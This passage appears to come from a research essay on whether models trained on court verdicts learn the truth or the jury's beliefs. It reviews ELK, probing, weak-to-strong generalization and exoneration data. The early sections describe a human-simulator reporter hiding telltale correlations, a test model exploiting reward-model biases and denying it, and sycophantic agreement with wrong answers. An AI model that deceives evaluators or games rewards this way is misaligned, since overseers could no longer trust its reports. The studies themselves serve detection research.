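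Developers can try to make training favour an honest reporter over a human simulator by penalising patterns that only the simulator would produce. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a harmless-looking action helps the SmartVault to corrupt its camera. When the system takes that action, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the action has two explanations for a safe-looking diamond and no reason to prefer either. A human simulator would therefore report tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in 25%, but both together in only 0.5%. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. An honest reporter's answers would not contain this strange correlation, so penalising it would favour honesty. However,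 a more elaborate simulator could find such correlations and adjust its answers to hide them.

### Reading answers from a model's internal activity

Developers can also look inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, simple model that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether a statement is true.

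Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes could recover the truth from models that gave wrong answers. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, making 96 "quirky" models. The training rewarded correct answers when the question contained the name Alice and a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for instance, the sum treated as correct for Bob was the true sum with its first digit increased by one.

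The researchers then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, recovery was 89%. Recovery also improved with more capable models.

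A version of the ELK ambiguity arises in this experiment. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to predict either. Probes on the middle layers mostly learned the correct answer and still predicted it on Bob's questions. Probes on later layers sometimes learned the model's output instead, and so were wrong when the model was. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, and which one occurred here depended largely on the layer.

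Some probes need almost no labels. Contrast-consistent search, which other researchers introduced in 2022, looks for a pattern in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Its main attraction was that it avoided the need for trusted labels, yet it recovered only 15% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, compared with 54% when they trained it on Alice's easy ones. It was also fragile on one model, where varying the wording of the questions cut its recovery from 67% to about zero, while the best method that used labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

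A separate method learned what the probes' outputs normally looked like on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from that pattern, rather than identifying the right answer. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without training on any untruthful examples.

The encouraging numbers depend partly on Alice, whose questions trained every quirky model to work out the truth and gave the researchers labels they could trust. A model trained only on verdicts has had no such training, although it may have learned a lot about the world from other text. The forum post *two challenges for elk* raises a more basic objection, that it is hard to distinguish a model's beliefs from the other things it represents. A probe that seems to read what a model believes about Cole might be reading what most people would say about him, and the two would differ only in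 divergent cases, where the verdict was wrong.

Later work has studied models that conceal something. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used a test model that had learned to exploit invented biases in a reward model, such as a preference for population figures in brackets, and to deny doing so. The researchers trained a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers. Switching them on afterwards makes the model review its own answer with access to its internal activity. This review caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and correctly cleared 95.3% of the others. Without the extra weights, the test model admitted nothing. An ordinary copy of the underlying model, reading only the text, caught 46.1% and cleared 98.3%.

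Some of the written reviews named the exact bias. This is good evidence that the reviewer used information from inside the model, because the biases were fictional and an outsider had no way of knowing about them. Accuracy was also just as high when the researchers left out training examples about exploiting rewards. But the outside reviewer had not received the same training in reviewing, so part of its disadvantage may come from lack of practice. Dietz and colleagues also trained each version only once and reported results from the best of several review instructions.

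### Students that outperform their supervisors

The first theorem predicts that a sufficiently capable model will copy its evaluator's learnable mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that real models often copied only some of them. The researchers, all at OpenAI, used a small language model as a stand-in for a fallible human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

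share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the large model trained on correct labels gets 90%, and the student gets 75%, then the student has recovered half the gap.

Across 22 language tasks, a student at the level of GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a model released four years earlier. With the smallest supervisor, it recovered about 25%. Also rewarding the student during training for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised that 25% to nearly 80%.

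The students did much worse at predicting human ratings of chatbot answers, which is what a reward model does. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The answers counted as correct in this task were the raters' own choices, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict the raters, including any errors they shared.

The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. Burns and colleagues expect that ordinary training on unlimited data would end in perfect imitation and recover none of the gap, which is consistent with the theorem. The students beat their supervisors because, after limited training, they had not fully learned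 to predict the supervisors' labels.

If greater capability leads to imitation, larger students should copy more errors, but Burns and colleagues found that they copied fewer. Burns and colleagues caution against relying on this result, because a small model's errors may be hard for a large model to imitate, whereas future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people think and may reproduce human errors easily.

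A further experiment supports that caution. The researchers built supervisors whose errors the student could reproduce exactly, because each supervisor used a subset of the student's information. The students barely improved on these supervisors. When the researchers replaced those errors with random ones, the students were far more accurate than their labels. In other tests they placed the errors on, for example, the longest questions, and the students learned that pattern quickly. The share of wrong labels was the same each time, and the outcome depended on how easy the errors were to learn.

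Later theory has made this more precise. One line of research, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises, relates the gain to "misfit", the amount by which the student's predictions differ from its supervisor's labels:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Here ε is a remainder that is small only under certain conditions. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.22. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero, so the formula does not guarantee any improvement over the supervisor. Many of these results also assume that the student can represent the truth.

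Researchers still disagree about what keeps a student from copying its supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student has greater capacity, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or training stops before the student has learned the errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the student has knowledge the supervisor lacks. If the two know different things, a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor at 70% and finish at 75%.

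In a review of the research, *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that student models still trail models trained on correct answers and inherit systematic errors unless the structure of the data happens to correct them. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from.

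A model trained on verdicts could learn to report what juries would believe instead of what it knows. A capable model should easily represent "juries believe detailed confessions", because it is a simple rule about a visible feature of the record. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most studies of weak-to-strong generalization assume clean data, although in practice the supervisor and the data often have systematic biases.

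### Telling the model how good its judge is

If a model is going to imitate its judge, developers might specify which judge it should imitate. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach to each training example a description of the judge who gave the feedback. When the model is in use, they describe a better judge than any in the training data. They hope the model has learned how answers change with the quality of the judge and can extend that pattern.

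In their first experiment, on political bias, they trained a small language model on articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each article with its viewpoint. They then asked the model for an "unbiased" response to each prompt in 1,350 new pairs, where the two prompts took opposite sides of a topic. An AI grader judged the responses even-handed for 64.8% of the pairs. The figure was 49.8% after training on the same articles without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels, so the benefit came from labels that matched the articles' viewpoints.

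The model scored 82.0% before any of this training. The biased articles lowered that score considerably, and the labels recovered a little under half of the loss. The grader also came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as showing the direction of the effects rather than their exact size.

The second experiment is closer to the problem of verdicts. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit sum, and the model says whether it is correct. A number s represents the evaluator's suggestibility, which determines the basic reward:

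| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| **User's sum is right** | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| **User's sum is wrong** | s | 1 |

When the evaluator's suggestibility, s, was above 1, the model got more reward for agreeing with a wrong sum than for correcting it. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model saw a label showing how suggestible the evaluator was. In the test, the label described an evaluator with no suggestibility, which the model had never encountered.

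Models trained without labels wrongly agreed with the user 47.9% of the time, almost the same as before training. With correct labels, that rate fell to an average of 21.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These averages combine six training runs in which the model learned to respond to the label and three in which it did not.

The successful runs show that a model can use a description of its judge to give better answers than unlabelled training produced. But the test was easier than the problem Christiano and colleagues posed. Whenever s was below 1, the training rewarded correcting a wrong sum more than agreeing with it, so the model had examples of honest behaviour under a labelled, fairly strict evaluator. In the SmartVault, by contrast, no evaluator of any grade can recognise the faked picture.

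The impossibility theorem still applies. Two models could respond identically to every description used in training but differ when they read "an evaluator who is never wrong". One might report the facts, and the other might report what people imagine such an evaluator would say. Harris and colleagues could check which kind of model they had because they knew the answer to every sum. They also set the suggestibility themselves, so they could label it exactly, whereas a court file doesn't record how easily the jury could have been misled.

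## What exoneration records show about how false convictions arise

New evidence sometimes shows, years after a trial, that a court convicted the wrong person. When officials clear that person, we can classify the case as divergent, because V was 1 and T was almost certainly 0. Researchers can then review the evidence the court had and work out why it convicted. The reason matters for a model trained on verdicts. Convictions based on a mistaken witness and on planted drugs both add a 1 to the training file, but a more careful jury could have avoided only the conviction based on the mistaken witness.

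### How the US Registry defines and codes a case

The main American collection of exoneration records is the National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three universities. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) counts 3,797 cases in the registry's main database, which starts in 1989, and another 475 from earlier years.

The National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data* defines an exoneration as a case in which officials re-examined the evidence after a conviction and lifted all the legal consequences. They can do so by declaring the person innocent, granting a complete pardon, acquitting the person of all related charges or dismissing those charges. New evidence of innocence must also have appeared. It must be evidence that nobody presented at trial or, if the person pleaded guilty, that neither the defendant nor the court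 knew about at the time.

The new evidence doesn't have to be the official reason for the decision. For example, a case still qualifies if a DNA test points to another man and the prosecutor drops the charges but says only that the witnesses have died. The Registry doesn't decide for itself who is innocent. It works from public information and relies on official actions, according to *Jessica Weinstock Paredes Declaration with Attachments* (Weinstock Paredes, 2023), a court statement on the Registry's methods.

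An exoneration is a second verdict, from an adjudicator who usually has more evidence than the first. It is a much better guide to T than the original conviction, but *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* (Denne, Sullivan and Neal, 2026) notes that some exonerated people may have committed the crime. NYU Law's *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a dispute over a district attorney's office that agreed to relief for some people who were not innocent, which created a "false impression" that all its cases were exonerations. The evidence of innocence is strongest when investigators also identify the real culprit.

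The National Registry of Exonerations codes each case for six contributing factors. The percentages since 1989 come from Toglia and colleagues' counts, and the 2024 percentages come from the Registry's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

| Factor | What it covers | Since 1989 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | Another person incriminated the defendant in a statement that was perjury, or would have been under oath | 65% | 72% |
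| Official misconduct | Police, prosecutors or other officials significantly abused their authority | 61% | 71% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | Faulty expert evidence may have led to a wrong conclusion | 29% | 29% |
| Inadequate legal defence | The trial lawyer's work was obviously and grossly inadequate | 28% | 33% |
| Mistaken identification | A witness mistook the defendant for the culprit | 27% | 26% |
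| False confession | Police treated something the defendant told them as an admission | 13% | 15% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because most cases have several factors. The percentages are minimums, since the Registry codes a factor only when it has positive evidence of it. The Registry doesn't count a guilty plea as a confession. It counts a prosecutor's withholding of evidence as misconduct even when it was an oversight, but doesn't count a police officer's lies to a suspect during questioning.

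By April 2026, the Registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. That number will rise, as the 2024 figure did, from 147 to 158 within a year. The Registry found official misconduct in 70 of the 97 cases (72%), according to passages of its report reproduced in *Putting the spotlight on 'Official misconduct'* (Levy, 2026). Officials had withheld evidence favourable to the defence in 55 cases, tampered with witnesses in 42 and committed perjury in 30. The Tennessee Innocence Project reports that the Registry found perjury or false accusation in 73% of cases.

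The biggest change was in forensic evidence. The Charles Smith Blog's *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (2026) quotes the Registry's count of 39 cases out of 97, or 40%. The count for 2024 is 44 of the 158 cases now on record, or 28%. A change of this size in so few cases may not mean much. The Registry also counts people rather than crimes, and six of the 97 were men convicted over a single killing in Chicago in 1987.

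### Why the European figures look different

The European Registry of Exonerations, founded in 2024, gives a different ranking. In its first 144 cases, from 20 countries, false confession was the most common of the five factors coded, at 35%, and official misconduct was the least common, at 17%. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) reports these figures and gives reasons to doubt that European police and courts differ this much from American ones.

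Access to documents matters most. In most of these countries, the researchers could not see court files, so they relied on published judgments, newspapers, books, documentaries and sometimes the defence lawyers. Evidence of misconduct is often in the court files. Of the 104 American cases with misconduct in 2024, 95 involved evidence that officials had failed to disclose, and reporters may never learn that such evidence existed. Schneider and colleagues say that their misconduct figure is almost certainly too low. Limited sources would also explain why they found more than one factor in only 34% of cases, compared with about 80% in the American Registry.

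The mix of crimes in the two collections does not explain the gap in misconduct. More than half of the European cases were homicides or attempted homicides, and American homicide exonerations involve misconduct even more often than other American exonerations do (79% in 2024).

Differences in coding can produce large gaps between datasets even when the underlying events are the same. The British registry separates inadequate disclosure from official misconduct, so some cases that the American Registry would code as misconduct appear there only as inadequate disclosure. The Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free innocent prisoners, lists four contributing factors, and official misconduct is not among them. The two American organisations had to reconcile discrepancies in how they coded cases, according to Criminal Legal News' *Collaborative Project Between Innocence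 Project and National Registry Exonerations Produces Interim Report*.

Missing documents are a weaker explanation for the gap in false confessions, because confessions should also go unrecorded when sources are poor. The mix of crimes probably accounts for only part of the gap. The American Registry includes roughly 640 drug cases, and if none of them involved a false confession, leaving them out would raise its overall false confession rate from 13% to about 15%. Even if all 22 false confessions in 2024 came from the 85 homicide cases, the rate among homicides would be 26%, still well below Europe's 35%.

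Schneider and colleagues offer another explanation. All the founders of the European registry specialise in false confessions, so they may already have known about more of these cases. The collection has only 51 such cases, so this could account for much of the difference.

The law also affects which errors reach a registry. The European registry leaves out convictions that a court overturned on an ordinary appeal before they became final, such as Amanda Knox's in Italy. In the Netherlands, three new judges review the whole case afresh on appeal, whereas American appeal courts mostly check whether the trial followed the rules. Dutch cases in the registry have therefore already survived a second look at the facts. False confessions may survive such reviews more often than other errors do, but nobody has tested this with the registry's data.

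The misconduct gap probably comes mostly from differences in what researchers could see and how they coded it. The confession gap may be partly real, but these 144 cases can't establish its size. Neither collection shows how often each cause occurs among all false convictions. The individual cases are therefore more useful here than the percentages, because they show what happened to the evidence before the court decided.

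### When the court believed weak evidence

Charlotte Pleytez and Lombardo Palacios were convicted in 2009 of a murder in West Hollywood after a witness mistakenly identified them. Pleytez was 20 when she was accused, and Palacios was 15 at the time of the crime. Both were sentenced to 50 years to life. They were exonerated in December 2024, when evidence identified the real culprits. The Registry also lists misleading forensic evidence as a factor in the case, but not perjury or official misconduct, so as far as anyone has shown, the witness was sincere and nobody falsified the file.

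False confessions and overstated forensic evidence can mislead a court in the same way. The court treats real but weak evidence, such as an expert's claim that two hairs match, as stronger than it is. A model trained on the verdicts learns to give evidence as much weight as juries do, so it also relies too heavily on eyewitness identifications.

That difference comes from the adjudicator and is persuadability in the strict sense. The record contains enough information for a better answer, but a more confident witness or a more impressive expert can change the verdict even though the facts of the case are the same.

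However, a false conviction alone doesn't prove that a jury was too easily persuaded. Suppose 97 of every 100 defendants with similar evidence against them are guilty. Juries that convict all 100 are weighing the evidence sensibly, but they still convict three innocent people. To show that juries give a kind of evidence too much weight, researchers need to know how often it is right, or run experiments that vary how it is presented while keeping the facts fixed.

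Several adjudicators can make the same mistake. In the Schiedam Park murder case in the Netherlands, which Toglia and colleagues describe, police used coercive questioning to obtain a false confession from a man, and every court that heard the case convicted him. He spent four years in prison before the real killer confessed and his DNA matched DNA from the scene. Dutch courts have professional judges and no juries, so legal training did not prevent the error. In Chew and colleagues' terms, the error came from the item, here the case itself, and adding more judges' verdicts to the training data would only have made the model more confident in the wrong label.

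Confessions can also be hard to classify. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice found that nearly all the false confessions in its database of DNA exonerations contained details that prosecutors said only the culprit could have known. Suppose Cole's confession includes the detail that the robber held the knife in his left hand. If a recording in the file shows an officer mentioning the left hand first, a careful jury could discover where the detail came from. If no recording exists and the officer denies having mentioned it first, the file itself is misleading, and careful reading may not help.

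### When the record was false or incomplete

Chicago police sergeant Ronald Watts and officers working with him planted drugs and weapons on people. Watts did it to extort money from them, according to Prison Legal News' *Report Shows Official Misconduct Responsible for More than Half of Exonerations*. After the corruption came to light, courts and prosecutors cleared more than 200 people of possession offences that had never happened.

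A court file in such a case might contain an officer's sworn statement, a bag of drugs and a laboratory report correctly identifying the bag's contents. This is strong evidence, and it would be reasonable for a court to convict on it, because in most cases with a similar file the defendant did have the drugs.

Suppose a model is trained on the verdicts from 1,000 drug possession trials with nearly identical case files. In 980 cases the officer's account is true, and in the other 20 the officer planted the drugs. Juries can't tell the two kinds of case apart, so they convict 95% of the defendants in each. The true-acceptance rate, s, and the false-acceptance rate, f, are both 0.95, so the verdicts contain no information about who is innocent.

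Training on the truth would barely help if the model had the same files. It would give every defendant a 98% chance of guilt and be as wrong about the 20 innocent defendants as the juries were. But if the files also named the arresting officer, and one officer had made all 20 false arrests and no other arrests, a model trained on the truth would learn that this officer's arrests were false. A model trained on verdicts would still predict a 95% chance of conviction in those cases, because the juries believed the officer every time.

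The officer persuaded the court in the everyday sense, but planting the drugs changed the evidence itself and not just its presentation, so even a perfect judge of that evidence would have convicted. Better judgement, or labels from a better judge, can correct for a witness the court overrated, but correcting a false record requires information from outside it, such as complaints about the same officer in other cases.

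Withheld evidence also makes a record incomplete. Toglia and colleagues describe a murder case, *Dennis v. Secretary, Pennsylvania Department of Corrections* (2016), in which three eyewitnesses identified the defendant, Dennis. He said he had been on a bus at the time and had seen a woman he knew. She remembered seeing him, but later in the day. Prosecutors had a receipt that supported his timing and did not disclose it. A model trained on the trial record would learn from an alibi that looked weaker than it was.

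A federal appeals court ruled for Dennis because of the missing documents, without deciding whether he was guilty. The judges also disagreed about the evidence the jury did see. Some stressed how unreliable eyewitnesses can be, while the dissenters found it "hard to discount the identification testimony of three eyewitnesses". The case may therefore involve both an incomplete record and too much trust in weak evidence.

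Perjury is often just as hard to detect from a file. In a Minneapolis burglary case that Levy quotes from the Registry, a neighbour said he was certain he had seen Sherman Townsend running from the house. Years later, in prison, the neighbour told Townsend that he had committed the burglary himself and had named Townsend to confuse the police. The jury could have been more cautious, since the people in the house couldn't identify Townsend and no physical evidence connected him to the burglary. But nothing in the Registry's account suggests that the jury could have learned that the neighbour was the burglar.

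Denne and colleagues examined all 339 American exonerations for child sexual abuse for recognisable signs of false accusation. The Registry had coded 85% of them as involving perjury or false accusation. The cases closely resembled confirmed cases of abuse in earlier research. For example, many children had delayed reporting, and 28% of the cases included some corroborating evidence. The study relied on short case summaries and compared them with published studies rather than a matched set of true cases. Still, it suggests that even with perfect labels, it would be hard for a model to separate true from false accusations using the features that researchers usually record.

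### When nobody weighed the evidence

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory had tested what the police found on them. The tests later found no illegal drugs. The county's conviction integrity unit, a team of prosecutors who review old convictions, discovered the pattern, and courts cleared the defendants over four years ending in 2016. The Registry put their number at nearly 200 in its 2024 report and nearly 140 in its 2025 report.

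The defendants in these cases pleaded guilty before the crucial evidence existed, so no jury misjudged it. Some may not have known they were innocent, since a person who buys a powder as cocaine can't easily check it. Their pleas recorded a decision to accept a punishment, and a model trained on them would learn which defendants make that decision. It might learn that people who can't afford bail plead guilty quickly, or that a generous offer produces a conviction within days. These patterns could predict V very well while containing little information about T.

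A label can even contradict the evidence in the same record. If a clerk adds the laboratory result to the file after the plea, and a researcher collects the data before the exoneration, the record will show "no controlled substance" with a label of 1. A model trained on enough of these examples would learn that a negative test does little to prevent a conviction.

People plead guilty for reasons unrelated to new evidence of guilt. The Registry's 2024 report describes the case of Kerry Max Cook, whom Texas courts twice convicted of murder and sentenced to death. After winning another trial, he agreed in 1999 to plead guilty in return for release on time served. Two months later, DNA results connected another man to the victim's clothing. A court did not declare Cook innocent until 2024. A researcher would be wrong to treat the 1999 plea as independent confirmation of the earlier verdicts.

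How easily jurors are persuaded can still affect a plea, because defendants consider what verdict they would get at trial, as in Cole's case. But the plea doesn't show how a jury would have responded. Researchers can at least separate pleas from trial verdicts when the court data record how each conviction came about.

Countries differ in how often false convictions begin with a guilty plea. The Netherlands has no established system of guilty pleas. In England and Wales, 87 of the 420 false convictions on record began with one, but 77 of those came from the Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on incorrect records from faulty accounting software.

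### What the Registry's counts leave out

False convictions commonly involve more than one contributing factor. Toglia and colleagues found an average of 2.2 per American case. Sandra Hemme falsely confessed to a murder at 20 and spent more than 43 years in prison in Missouri. Prosecutors had not disclosed favourable evidence when she pleaded guilty, and her lawyer had not investigated the mental health problems that could have shown the confession was false. The Registry's codes don't show whether the confession, the incomplete record or the plea was decisive. Adding the percentages for mistaken identification, false confession and forensic evidence would therefore not give the share of false convictions that persuadability caused.

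The Registry also has no comparison group of correct convictions. Its misconduct figures measure misconduct in exonerations and not in all cases, as the ABA Journal noted in its account of an earlier Registry study. The same applies to confessions. Suppose a court system produces 10,000 convictions, of which 500 are false, and 13% of the false ones, or 65, involve a confession. The risk that a conviction with a confession is false depends on how common confessions are among the 9,500 correct convictions:

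| Correct convictions that involve a confession | All convictions with a confession | Share of these that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 255 | 25% |
| 13% | 1,300 | 5% |
| 40% | 3,865 | 1.7% |

The Registry's figure of 13% is compatible with all three rows. In the top row, convictions involving a confession are more likely than average to be false, and in the bottom row they are less likely. Estimating the false-acceptance rate, f, would also require knowing how many innocent people confessed and went free. The Registry doesn't include those people, or guilty people whom juries acquitted.

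The Registry contains only errors that somebody discovered and had enough reason to pursue, and discoveries often come in clusters. In 2022 it recorded 105 drug exonerations, 99 of them in the county that includes Chicago, where investigations into Watts had led to reviews of many old cases. Serious crimes also dominate the records. Of the 147 people in the 2024 report, 85 had been convicted of homicide and only one of a misdemeanour.

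## How false convictions are detected, and how many are missed

Nobody routinely checks a conviction once a case is over. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, point out that most American convictions come from guilty pleas, few of which courts review, and that most convicted people never have a lawyer again.

Appeals catch few false convictions, because American appeal courts mostly check procedure. Of the first 200 people cleared by DNA in the United States, only 28 had won any relief on appeal, according to Toglia and colleagues. In the other 172 cases the courts upheld the conviction, often because they considered the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" or an error at trial harmless. A researcher who had collected those cases before the DNA tests and treated a failed appeal as confirmation of guilt would have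 accepted all 172 false labels.

### Routes to an exoneration

Most exonerations therefore depend on evidence from outside the trial record, of which DNA is the best-known kind. An Oklahoma court sentenced Ronald Williamson to death in 1988, and he won a new trial in 1997 because his lawyer had been inadequate. DNA tests cleared him in 1999, while he was waiting for that trial.

Other false convictions are detected when a witness recants. No eyewitness or physical evidence placed Gilbert Merritt at the scene of a 2001 murder in Norfolk, Virginia, but an acquaintance testified that he had admitted being involved. She later recanted and said that a detective, Glenn Ford, had coerced her testimony. Ford's 2010 conviction for perjury and other crimes made her account easier to believe, but Merritt was not fully cleared until 2024. Evidence can also emerge from police and prosecution files, as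 it did for Sandra Hemme after 43 years.

Increasingly, professionals look for this evidence. Innocence organisations, which investigate prisoners' claims and represent them in court, took part in 53 of the 147 exonerations in the National Registry of Exonerations' 2024 report. Prosecutors' conviction integrity units helped with 62. The two worked together on 22, so at least one was involved in 93 cases, or 63%. The number of exonerations without such help has been fairly stable since 1989, which suggests that professionals account for at least some of the growth in exonerations. The people cleared in 2024 had been wrongly imprisoned for an average of 13.5 years.

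Each route finds some false convictions much more easily than others:

| Route | What it needs | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| DNA test | A surviving sample that the culprit left | Most crimes without biological evidence |
| Recantation | A witness who knows the testimony was false and will admit it | Sincere mistakes |
| Disclosed files | A written trace that officials kept | Misconduct that nobody recorded |
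| Innocence organisation | Enough staff to spend years on a case | Convictions with short sentences |
| Prosecutors' review unit | A chief prosecutor willing to run one | Convictions in places without a unit |

The selection is visible in the Registry's figures. All 15 of Pennsylvania's exonerations in 2024 came from Philadelphia, where the prosecutors' unit worked on eight of them. Of the 26 in Texas, 17 involved a single Houston narcotics officer. Murder accounts for 39% of all exonerations since 1989, but murder and manslaughter together accounted for 4.7% of the men entering Pennsylvania's prisons during the period covered by *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners* (Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway, 2018).

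If Cole is innocent, he is unlikely to be exonerated. The robber left nothing to test, and the clerk never identified Cole, so there is no identification to retract. If Cole pleaded guilty and served the average 76 months, he would be free long before most exonerated people are, and an innocence organisation would have more urgent cases.

### The Virginia retest

A less skewed estimate requires checking convictions that nobody had picked out as doubtful. Virginia could do this largely by accident. Between 1973 and 1987, Mary Jane Burton, an analyst at the state's forensic laboratory, and colleagues she trained attached swabs and cuttings of stained cloth to their paper files. The state destroyed almost all its other forensic evidence from the period. In 2005, after the saved samples had helped clear several people, the governor ordered the laboratory to test every sample.

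Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions*, used the results to estimate how many of the convictions were false. The laboratory had assigned work to its analysts at random, so they considered the surviving files a nearly unbiased sample. They focused on 430 convictions for crimes that involved a sexual assault, including some murders, because DNA was rarely conclusive in homicides without one. In 231 of the 430, the tests could show whether the convicted person was a possible source of the DNA.

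When the DNA came from someone else, the researchers also had to decide whether the defendant might still be guilty. Five of them read each available court file independently and then agreed on a classification. The 430 convictions divide as follows:

| Result of the retest | Convictions |
|---|---|
| No conclusion about the source of the DNA | 199 |
| DNA strengthens the case against the convicted person | 186 |
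| DNA excludes the convicted person, but this is not enough to support a claim of innocence | 16 |
| DNA excludes the convicted person and supports a claim of wrongful conviction | 29 |

Dividing 29 by 231 gives 12.6%. In a sample of this size, chance alone leaves a 95% margin of roughly 8% to 17%.

The third row is there because a guilty man may leave no DNA. In one rape case, the co-defendant testified that both men had taken part, the convicted man had confessed to attempted rape, and a urologist said he might have been impotent at the time. The researchers moved this case out of the fourth row. They kept another case in the fourth row, in which a man had pleaded guilty to statutory rape. The court file showed that he had first denied any contact with the victim and that she had initially been unsure when she picked him out of a line-up.

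Court files often changed the classification. An earlier analysis, based almost entirely on laboratory files, estimated that DNA supported exoneration in 8% to 15% of sexual assault convictions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *What Percent of Convictions Are Mistaken?* (2012). After consulting court files, Walsh and colleagues moved 14 convictions out of the category that supported exoneration and none into it. Of the 31 that remained, including two without a sexual assault, only 11 had relevant new information from the courts. Five others were known exonerations, and for the remaining 15 the researchers found either no file or nothing relevant in it. If those 15 would have changed category as often as the cases with informative files did, about eight more would drop out, and the estimate would fall to around 9%. This calculation is rough, but it shows how much the result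 depends on the missing information.

The files for the five known exonerations were missing from the first analysis because earlier tests on Burton's samples had already cleared these people. Leaving them out would have removed false convictions from the sample just because somebody had already detected them. Adding only successes to a sample usually inflates the result, but Walsh and colleagues found no sign of other early tests that had failed to clear anyone.

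### From 12.6% to 11.6%

The 231 convictions with a usable result were not typical of all 430. Tests gave usable results more often in cases less than 40 years old and in cases where the most serious conviction was for rape rather than murder. Walsh and colleagues corrected for this with inverse probability weighting, which weights each case by one divided by the chance that a case of its kind produced a usable result.

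Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of the 430 cases are newer and 200 of those give a result, while 130 are older and only 31 give one. Each newer result then stands for 300/200 = 1.5 cases, and each older one for 130/31, or about 4.2. If 27 of the newer results and two of the older ones support a claim of innocence, the weighted estimate is

(27 × 1.5 + 2 × 4.2) / 430 = 11.4%

The unweighted figure would be 12.6%, because it gives newer cases too much influence. The actual correction weighted cases by both age and offence, and produced 11.6%.

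The weighting works if, among cases of the same age and offence, those without a DNA result include false convictions at the same rate as those with one, which may not be true. For example, a sample might be useless because the attacker left very little DNA, and such attacks might differ in other ways. The weights also can't correct for convictions that never entered the laboratory's files. The archived dataset, *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions, Virginia, 1973-1987* (Walsh 2021), defines the population as homicide and sexual assault convictions for which physical evidence survived.

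Samuel Gross, a founder of research on exonerations, commented on the study in *New Study Estimates Rate of False Convictions at 11.6%* (2017). He pointed out that the rate for all such convictions would be below 11.6% if Virginia's courts convicted many people without sending anything to the laboratory and those defendants were more often guilty. He still called the study highly important and treated it as support for a growing consensus that 1% to 5% of serious felony convictions in the United States are false. He also noted that police now use DNA before trial to rule out innocent suspects in rape cases, so many of these errors would be less likely today.

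Walsh and colleagues say that 11.6% may be an upper bound, since some of the 29 could be guilty. That is reasonable for mistakes about who committed the crime, but a DNA match is weak evidence of guilt when both sides agree that sex took place and disagree about consent. A false conviction in such a case would be counted among the 186 that the DNA appeared to strengthen.

The study offers only weak evidence about other states. Walsh and colleagues compared how often courts dismissed felony cases in 1985. Virginia courts dismissed 33%, compared with an average of 16% across the states examined, but the researchers did not find the difference statistically significant. Dismissal rates for all felonies are also weak evidence of how often rape trials end in error.

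### Doubts about Mary Jane Burton

Since the study appeared, Burton's work has come under investigation. The journalist Tessa Kramer presented records in the podcast *Admissible: Shreds of Evidence* suggesting that Burton had altered results. *MJB Cases*, a presentation by Jenkins, the forensic department's lawyer, describes a scientific committee's review of the allegations. The committee found that Burton had changed a typing result in the logbook and the report in one rape case, and had reported a type that did not exist in a homicide case. It was most concerned about two men who had since been exonerated, Winston Scott and Marvin Grimm.

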